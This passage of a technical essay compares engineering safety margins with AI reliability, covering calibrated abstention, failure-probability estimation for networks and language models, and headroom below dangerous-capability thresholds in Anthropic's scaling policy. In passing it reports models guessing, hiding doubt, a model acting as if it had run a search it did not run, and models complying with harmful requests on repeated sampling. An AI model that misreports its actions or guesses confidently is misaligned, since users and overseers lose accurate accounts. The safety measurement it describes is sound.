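| 0.8 | 70% | 6.1% | 730 | 15.7% | 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 2.6% | 630 | 12.0% | 1,100 |
| 0.98 | 30% | 1.0% | 730 | 10.0% | 1,000 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

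For the calibrated model, the cost is lowest at a bar of 0.9, as Chow's rule predicts. A bar of 0.98 cuts the risk further, but only by abstaining on 200 questions that the model would have got right 95% of the time. At a bar of 0.9, the overconfident model has a risk of 12%, while its stated confidences imply 2.6%. Even at its best bar, its cost is the same as that of answering nothing, so it is worthless for this job, and you could not tell that from its output alone.

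Developers can correct this kind of overconfidence if they have enough cases with known answers, because the more confident answers are still the more accurate ones. They only need to learn that answers given with 0.99 confidence are right 90% of the time. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. Temperature scaling cannot help when confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model in heavy snow is wrong 40% of the time at every level of confidence, raising the confidence threshold discards some answers, but the rest are still wrong 40% of the time.

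Ortiz measured the trade between coverage and risk on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 still frames from each video and stated its confidence in each answer. With a very low confidence threshold, it answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. A higher threshold cut the risk to 9.4% at a coverage of 63.7%, and the calibration error was only 0.018. The trade worked as it should, but the 9.4% comes from 18 errors in 191 answers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

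### Safety valves and thicker walls

Möller and Hansson divide the ways of making things safe into four strategies. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, such as by building an airship without hydrogen. A safety reserve adds capacity. "Safe fail" means the system remains safe when it fails in its intended operation, as with a fuse or a boiler's safety valve. Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow this classification and count abstention as safe fail.

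The classification matters because engineers rate a boiler's wall and its valve by different numbers. A thicker wall lets the boiler withstand more pressure. A valve doesn't strengthen the wall but releases steam before the pressure reaches the wall's limit, so an engineer wants to know when the valve opens and how often it sticks. Abstention is like the valve, because a model that abstains on hard scans is no better at reading them.

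The comparison with a valve in one respect makes abstention look more reliable than it is. Steam pressure opens the valve directly, whereas a model's confidence usually comes from the same network as its answer. An input that causes a wrong answer can also cause high confidence in it, so the model answers when it should abstain.

The distance between a model's confidence and the bar for answering is a margin against overconfidence. If the confidence is 0.97 and the bar is 0.9, the true probability could be up to 0.07 lower than stated before answering became the worse choice. This is not a margin against error, because 3 in 100 such answers are wrong even with perfect calibration, whereas a rope with a known margin holds its load every time. Expressed as a factor, the stated chance of error is 0.03 and the break-even chance is 0.10, so errors could be 3.3 times as frequent as stated. A developer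 who wants a factor of at least 2 on every answer can require a confidence of at least 0.95 before the model answers, but the factor is meaningful only if someone has bounded the overconfidence.

Nobody can calibrate confidence where there are no data. A simple model might learn from moles between 2 and 10 millimetres wide that wider moles are more often malignant. Its scores follow an S-shaped curve, with a confidence of 50% at 6 millimetres and 88% at 10. For a mark 30 millimetres wide, the same curve gives 99.999%, although the training data included no examples of that size and the mark may be a harmless birthmark. The near-certainty comes entirely from the assumption that the curve continues. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that low confidence is the wrong trigger for abstention in such regions, and that a case with a rare combination of features should always go to a person. That requires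 a separate check for rarity, which is subject to the limits of novelty detectors.

### Scoring that makes abstention worthwhile

A language model can answer "I don't know", but developers often train and select models in ways that discourage that answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a developer who picks models by their scores will end up with models that guess. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

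They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer that is right with probability p is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. Compared with a right answer, abstaining then costs 1 point and an error costs 10, so this is Chow's rule with d at a tenth.

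Earlier tests also penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target, t, which sets the penalty, stated in the question. One model can then score best under every penalty by answering fewer questions as t rises, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Testers can check whether a model adjusts this way by varying t and comparing error rates, without asking the model for a probability.

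The same idea works in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding a model only for right answers often damages calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects. They therefore had the model state its confidence and added a penalty to the reward. The penalty was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 0.7 and 0.30 when it states 1. The average penalty is lowest at 0.7, so the score favors honest confidence. Accuracy and calibration both improved.

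### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guessed when it did not have the right answer.

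The rates differ widely between models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 59% covers only the questions the model did not get right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The published rates, accuracies and net scores are enough to work out the coverage and selective risk of three of the models, if partial answers count as abstentions. The last two columns show the score when a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the firm's own net score, and when it loses 9.

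| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% | 48 | −91 |

Opus ranks first if only right answers count, Carbon with a penalty of 1, and Argon with a penalty of 9. The penalty of 9 in the last column is harsh on Opus, because nobody had told the models to expect such a penalty. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it got between about 65% and 79% of the questions right, which implies a selective risk of between 14% and 24%.

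Knowing more does not make a model guess less. One of the lowest guessing rates, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. Among OpenAI's models, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra. A hospital or bank that tuned its procedures to one version could find the next one much more likely to guess.

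*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The questions came from 20 datasets and included some with false premises, some with unknown answers and some about events after the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted information needed to solve ordinary problems. A separate language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and it was right in 88% of a sample that people had checked.

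Size made almost no difference between versions of the same model with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Further training for step-by-step reasoning made things worse. The two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics. They often invented the missing information, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, the network already contains the signal for a better safety valve.

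All these models are now old. The newer figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try, although recalling facts is a different task from noticing that a question lacks information. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate rises from 4% at medium reasoning effort to 11% at high effort, which hints that the problem with reasoning persists.

### Confidence when conditions change

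A confidence threshold set on one kind of data has to work on others. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration deteriorates under distribution shift, even where accuracy is partly preserved. Wiles and colleagues later found that larger models with more training data tend to have better accuracy and calibration under shift.

The newest methods reduce the damage from distribution shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates models on mathematics problems in some languages and tests them in others. The calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assign to their own words. These errors are averaged over all confidence levels. If answers at a confidence threshold of 0.9 were overconfident by the same amounts, 18% of them would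 be wrong with the new method and 24% with the old one, rather than the 10% assumed in Chow's rule. The shift also invalidates the method's statistical guarantee, as it does for conformal methods.

Another result from the same study is more worrying for anyone choosing a method by its test results. One variant, which used the word probabilities as an input, was well calibrated on data similar to its calibration data. But when it was moved from one collection of mathematics problems to another, it did worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to improve.

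*CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tests them on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved on two of the three new question sets. The third was a more extreme shift and needed separate treatment, and the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests its method on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on a language model trained on easy science questions and then given other question sets. On the photographs, its calibration error was lower than that of most rival methods at every level of corruption. Such comparisons help a developer choose a method, but they do not bound the error in untested conditions.

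Ortiz also tested the effect of removing evidence. When the model received 6 frames from each video instead of up to 18, its median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence. The other figures support a milder conclusion. The confidence threshold that had given a 9% error rate still gave 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, so confidence must have dropped on enough questions to keep the error rate steady. Some questions also need only one frame, and a steady 0.9 is reasonable for those. Ortiz proposes capping confidence according to how much evidence the system received, which is sensible under either reading because the cap would depend less on the network's own judgement.

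### What abstention needs from its surroundings

Varshney and Alemzadeh note that handing a case to a person suits decisions with enough time to spare, but that on a scale of milliseconds the only option is something like a dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. A scan can wait overnight for a radiologist, but a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 300 metres in the ten seconds its driver might need to take over.

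The fallback also has to be competent. If radiologists misread 15% of the scans that a model passes on, each abstention counts as at least 0.15 of an error, and more if their time is included. Under Chow's rule, the model's confidence threshold for answering should then be no higher than 0.85. The 15% has to be measured on the scans that the model passes on. These are likely to be harder than average, so the radiologists' overall error rate would probably understate the fallback's errors.

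Human reviewers can also run out of capacity. Two radiologists who can read 150 scans a day will manage if a model abstains on 100 of its 1,000. If the hospital buys a new scanner whose images lower the model's confidence, that number might jump to 400. The model would be working as its developers intended, but the radiologists would have to rush or let a backlog build up. Abstentions tend to arrive together because they share a cause, which may also make the radiologists' work harder.

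If no person can step in, the system needs a safe state to stop in. A driverless train can usually stop on the track, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A language model answering trivia questions can safely say "I don't know", but one that is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by carrying on.

### Abstention and the five conditions

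A model's confidence and its threshold for answering are both probabilities, but they are not the demand and capacity that a safety factor compares. The closest pair is the model's overconfidence and the distance between its confidence and the threshold. This pair omits the difficulty of the question, which still has no unit.

Developers can bound the error rate at a given confidence level by checking answers, but they cannot find the point at which a particular answer fails. Checking is also slow at high confidence levels, where errors are rare.

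More reserve means fewer errors among the answered cases, as long as more confident answers are more accurate. But more reserve improves the system as a whole only up to a point. In the first table, the calibrated model's cost rose again once the threshold passed 0.9, and it would rise more steeply with a poor fallback.

The demand on the model can change in response to the confidence threshold. A user who gets "I don't know" may rephrase the question until the model answers, so the answers that pass the threshold will include more cases where the model happened to overestimate its chance of being right. Training that rewards only right answers can also raise the confidence that the threshold relies on.

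As with enlarged boxes, the weakest point is that the reserve measured in testing may not survive in use. Ortiz's bar kept its error rate when frames were missing, but the variant that failed between two sets of mathematics problems shows that good calibration in testing can disappear after a modest change. Abstention can make a system much safer when there is time, help and somewhere safe to stop. Engineers should specify it as they would a safety valve, by stating how often it triggers and how often it fails to trigger under named conditions.

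## Failure probability and the reliability index

Modern building codes set safety factors so that structures reach a target reliability index, usually 3.8 over 50 years in Europe. An engineer with enough data can do without the factors and calculate the index directly. Developers could in principle do the same for a neural network by estimating how often it fails and comparing the result with a target. Standards for safety-critical electronics have allowed this approach less readily than building codes have. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, believed that the standards of the time did not allow a component with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements, but their proposals still included measuring the rate of dangerous failures.

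### The nearest failing point

The rope's index came from a short formula because only two normal variables were involved. Most structures have more variables, less convenient distributions and a limit state that only a computer program can evaluate. For these, engineers often use the first-order reliability method, or FORM, which *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) traces to work by Hasofer and Lind in 1974. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) calls it a standard solution, mainly because it is cheap, and describes four steps:

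1. Rescale the uncertain inputs so that each becomes an independent standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Search for the failing point closest to the origin, which represents average conditions. This is the design point.
3. Replace the real boundary between safe and failed with a flat one that touches it at the design point.
4. Calculate the failure probability from the flat boundary.

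The distance found in step 2 is the index β, and the probability in step 4 is Φ(−β).

The same steps work for a classifier. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a photograph, and the sign reader fails if the noise changes its answer. Rescaling then just means dividing by σ. If r is the length of the smallest disturbance that changes the answer,

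β = r / σ

If the design point, the nearest input that causes failure, is at distance r = 0.38 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, then the reliability index β = r/σ is 3.8. An adversarial attack searches for the design point and gives an upper bound on β, while a certified radius divided by σ gives a lower bound. Randomized smoothing does the calculation in reverse, deriving a distance from a probability under noise.

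### From distance to probability

If the boundary is flat, a reliability index of 3.8 means a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Only movement towards the boundary can then cause a failure, and noise rarely moves an image 3.8 standard deviations in one particular direction.

Suppose instead that the boundary is a sphere, so that failure lies 3.8 away in every direction. The index is still 3.8, but the component fails whenever the length of the rescaled noise exceeds 3.8. With d uncertain inputs, the square of that length is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, which average 1 each, so the length is typically about √d.

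| Uncertain inputs | Typical length of the noise | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | almost 100% |

For a beam with two uncertain loads, assuming a flat failure boundary understates the failure probability by at most a factor of ten. For a network with 1,000 inputs, the same assumption can give a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 when failure is nearly certain. It can also greatly overstate the probability, because the nearest failing point may lie in a tiny region that noise almost never reaches.

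A second-order version of the method fits a curved surface at the design point. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes both versions as "local reliability methods" with several well-known limitations. Neither can account for bends in the boundary away from the design point, or for a separate failure region slightly farther away.

Photographs have far more than 1,000 inputs. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step has a length of about 1.5. If the photograph has a certified radius of 1, β is at least 255, and with a flat boundary the network would practically never fail. But almost every noisy copy lies outside the certified radius, so the certificate alone doesn't rule out that the network fails on nearly all of them. The simplest way to estimate the failure probability is to run the network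 on noisy copies and count the failures.

### Counting clean trials

Counting works for any kind of input, as long as the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

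A thousand trials without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability. Matching a reliability index of 3.8 takes about 41,400 trials without a failure, or about 65,600 if one fails.

That is an index of 3.8 for each decision, whereas the European target covers 50 years. A sign reader that handles 100 signs a day makes about 1.8 million readings in that time. If any misreading counts as a failure and failures are independent, meeting the target requires a failure probability of at most 4 in 100 billion per reading. Showing this by testing would take about 76 billion trials without a failure. Engineers don't test bridges this way either, because they can calculate a bridge's index from theory, but developers of learned components depend much more on trials.

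The 3/n rule also assumes testers notice every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an OpenAI audit that looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. Finding none would give a bound of 0.4 per 100,000 under the 3/n rule. The researchers set their threshold at 2.9 per 100,000 because they assumed the audit would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

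Measuring a failure probability takes more trials than bounding it. To get the relative error down to 10%, testers need about 100 failures, which means ten million trials if the network fails once in 100,000.

### Making failures less rare

One way reliability engineers reduce the number of trials they need is splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts splitting to estimate the proportion of inputs for which a network violates some property. The method could emulate formal verification on benchmark problems, and it scaled to larger networks. It also estimates how often a property fails, whereas a verifier shows only whether it can fail. When the method finds no violation, however, the result is a statistical estimate and not a proof.

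In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation, the structural engineers' form of splitting, to language models. One failure they studied was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), which wastes computing power. They used a small language model to turn 200 standard normal variables into a prompt of about 40 tokens, so the problem had the same form as one in structural reliability. They then ran 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% with the longest answers, generated variations of those prompts whose answers stayed above the cutoff for that 10%, and repeated the process.

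For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 answers, while plain sampling would need about 300,000 for a relative error of 10%. On open models, the average estimates agreed with plain sampling in all four cases the researchers checked.

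Importance sampling also reduces the number of trials needed. Testers pick inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correct for that choice when they estimate the failure rate. If they pick an input 50 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each. On three small models, the method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. Two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test would hardly reveal.

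A language model's answer can also vary when the question stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the answers. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

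### Events too rare to find

All these methods have to find some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that would work even when nobody can find one. They gave random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated the probability that the model would choose a particular next token. They chose tokens whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the researchers ran it 4.3 billion times to get the reference values.

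Their main alternative to importance sampling works on the model's last internal state, a list of 512 numbers. They rescaled the states from a sample of inputs and found the shortest vector that makes the model output the target token, which is essentially FORM's design point. They then split each state into a part along that vector and a remainder, and combined each of these parts with every remainder. This gives up to 4 billion artificial states, but it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods did better than plain sampling.

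*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a form of splitting that moves through internal states instead of texts. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. When underestimates are much worse, the recombination method is best because it errs on the side of caution, and a structural engineer would probably choose it for the same reason. The reference values are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence,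 not safety certification, and nobody has shown that the results apply to large models.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not done so yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each query in a small test and extrapolate from the ten highest values. If p is the highest chance expected among n queries, their method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

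For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of failure of e^−10, about 1 in 22,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of e^−8, about 1 in 3,000. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a fifth. Two more tenfold increases, each with the same effect, reduce it to 5.12, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 1 in 170.

The researchers tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of one particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, though the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal curve to the transformed probabilities of all the sampled queries. As with the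 ropes, the forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

A tenfold error in failure probability is large by structural standards. If the true probability is ten times the estimate, an index calculated as 3.8 should be about 3.2, which is below the European target even for structures whose failure would have minor consequences. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are more useful as warnings that a failure will eventually appear in use than as evidence that a model meets a target.

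### Defining the conditions of use

Each of these estimates depends on the distribution of inputs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure under a given operational profile, which is a probability distribution over all the tasks the model might receive.

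Suppose a sign reader makes no mistakes on 41,400 photographs taken in dry weather, but one photograph in 1,000 will show snow when the car is in use. The reader could still get every snowy sign wrong, so the bound on its overall failure probability is 0.00007 plus 0.001, about fifteen times the target. Testing more dry photographs would reduce only the 0.00007. To claim an index of 3.8, the developer has to know that conditions missing from the test make up less than 7 in 100,000 of all use.

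Engineers have measured wind and traffic for decades, and measurements from one bridge help with the next. Nobody has a comparable record of what people will ask a new language model, and small changes in the mix of requests can greatly change the failure rate because failures cluster. In a juggling-ball problem from Kim and colleagues, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. If that fraction came up ten times as often in use as in the test, the failure rate would be roughly eight times as high. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

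Eshra and colleagues also changed the small language model that generated their prompts, and some estimates moved by up to two orders of magnitude. One model gave extremely long answers to 55% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. Their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correspond to reliability indices of 3.4 and 2.2, which resemble figures in a building code. But these results apply to artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

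Real conversations are a better source. Williams and colleagues took the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, they were more accurate in 8.

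The worst prediction was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the real software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging, but it covers only modest changes from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools or uses could change the conversations much more, and that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

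When a model works through a long task of hundreds of steps and remembers what it has done, an early mistake can cause later ones, so the steps don't count as independent trials. A tester could treat each whole task as a single trial, but 41,400 trials would then require running 41,400 complete tasks.

### The index and the five conditions

For sensor noise, the first-order reliability method (FORM) expresses demand and capacity in the same unit, the standard deviation of the noise. An estimated failure probability has no separate demand and capacity. It can be converted into a reliability index, which is a number of standard deviations, but those standard deviations don't correspond to a physical quantity that an engineer could measure on site.

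Developers can bound a failure probability by testing, but only down to about 3/n after n trials with no failures. Splitting and importance sampling can estimate the probability of rarer failures, but they may return zero when the true probability is above zero.

A lower failure probability means fewer failures by definition, whereas a lower braking threshold or a larger certified radius may not reduce failures. A larger distance computed by FORM may not either, because a network whose boundary is farther away but more curved can fail more often.

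The demand depends on the reserve whenever people respond to the model, for instance by repeating a harmful request until one attempt works.

The failure probability measured in testing holds in use only if the operational profile stays the same. An engineer who can measure a sensor's noise, and has checked the shape of the boundary by sampling, can give a network a reliability index that means much the same as a rope's. For a language model that is open to the public, the best available figure is a forecast based on recent conversations, and developers have to update it as people find new uses for the model.

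## Headroom below dangerous-capability thresholds

The reserves described so far protect against a model that does its job badly. A language model can also cause harm because it is too capable, for example by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability that they believe call for stronger safeguards. Headroom is how far a model's measured ability falls below such a threshold.

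For the sign reader in fog, ability was the capacity, so more of it made the car safer. Below a capability threshold, ability is instead the demand, and the capacity comes from safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights. This is much like a bridge with a posted weight limit, where the model is the lorry, the safeguards are the bridge and the threshold is the sign. A 10-tonne lorry on a bridge with a 40-tonne limit has a headroom factor of 4. But AI developers produce more capable models every few months, so they can keep the same factor only by strengthening the safeguards just as fast.

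### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set a numerical headroom. It divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and put Anthropic's own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place.

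A model could pass a dangerous-capability threshold between two tests, because developers train models in a few discrete sizes and a serious test takes a long time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, and committed to repeating them after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in technique. If better methods let a developer use 1 unit of computing power to train a model that used to take 5, the model's effective compute is 5. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures of ability such as the model's loss on test data, or how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

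Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 10. In the worst case, one test is at just under 10 units and finds nothing. The next is at just under 40, where the alarm goes off with a remaining factor of about 60/40, or 1.5. In the best case, a test at exactly 10 leaves a factor of 6. If the timing is uniformly random on a logarithmic scale, the median remaining factor is 3.

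The last factor of 1.5 was there because Anthropic planned to continue training while the tests ran. If a training run uses computing power at a steady rate and takes 80 days to reach 40 units, it will reach 60 after another 40 days, so the testers would have to finish before then.

If the alarm went off and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic could put it in place and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the alarm had gone off too early, because the buffer was larger than 6 and the model was far from dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests and continue. A rope that is stronger than the code requires stays stronger in use, but here a larger buffer than required was a reason to keep training.

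The factor of 6 was also a forecast. Placing an alarm six times below the danger level requires knowing how much effective compute separates a model that can do the warning tasks from a dangerous one, and nobody had built a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that the whole scheme unavoidably involved some "building the airplane while flying it".

### What better elicitation can use up

A test may also bring out less than a model could do with better prompting, tools or further training. This shortfall is the elicitation gap. Anthropic tried to keep it small by testing with techniques close to the best it had, and its definition of level 3 counted anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training. But Anthropic also wrote that it was not yet possible to put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. One reason is that a commercial model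 may refuse a dangerous task it is able to perform, and a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away.

Published figures suggest that the gap can be large. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) expresses improvements as compute-equivalent gains. A gain of 5 means the developer would otherwise have needed five times the training compute to get the same benefit. Most of the techniques the paper surveys had gains of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had improved the model's performance on autonomous tasks about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

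Suppose Anthropic's testers overlook a technique with a gain of 5. Anyone who knows the technique can then raise a model that measures just under 10 units to just under 50, which is still below the danger level of 60. At the next test the model measures just under 40, and the technique raises it to just under 200, more than three times the danger level. To cover both the test interval and the missed technique, the buffer would have to be 4 × 5, or 20, and that leaves no allowance for the time testing takes. If the missed technique had a gain of 20, the buffer would have to be 80.

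That calculation is pessimistic. Testers already use many of the techniques in the survey, so only the ones they miss matter. A gain on a mathematics benchmark may not carry over to weapons design, and two techniques often fix the same weakness, in which case their gains do not multiply. But people keep inventing techniques after a model's release, when the developer has already chosen its safeguards. Anthropic planned to repeat the tests every three months for this reason, and it acknowledged that higher levels might need a more conservative buffer. The sixfold buffer probably covered the test interval, but it did not cover much of an elicitation gap as well.

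### From a number to an argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, thirteen months after introducing it. It explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict with confidence what the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. It also replaced preset tests, which could miss new risks or trigger too early, with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic extended the maximum wait between tests for improvements made after training from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

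In the same revision, Anthropic decided that the autonomous abilities it had originally had in mind did not require level 3 safeguards, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In terms of the bridge, the engineers reassessed it and raised the posted limit. That decision may well have been right, but headroom can grow this way without any change to the lorry or the bridge.

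The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no numerical buffer. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" about the remaining risk, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with the model's help. Anthropic does not promise to follow every recommendation if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its commitments include publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

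One threshold, for automated research, is still defined with numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. These numbers define the danger level but not how far below it a developer should stop. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, which would act as a buffer, but it sets none.

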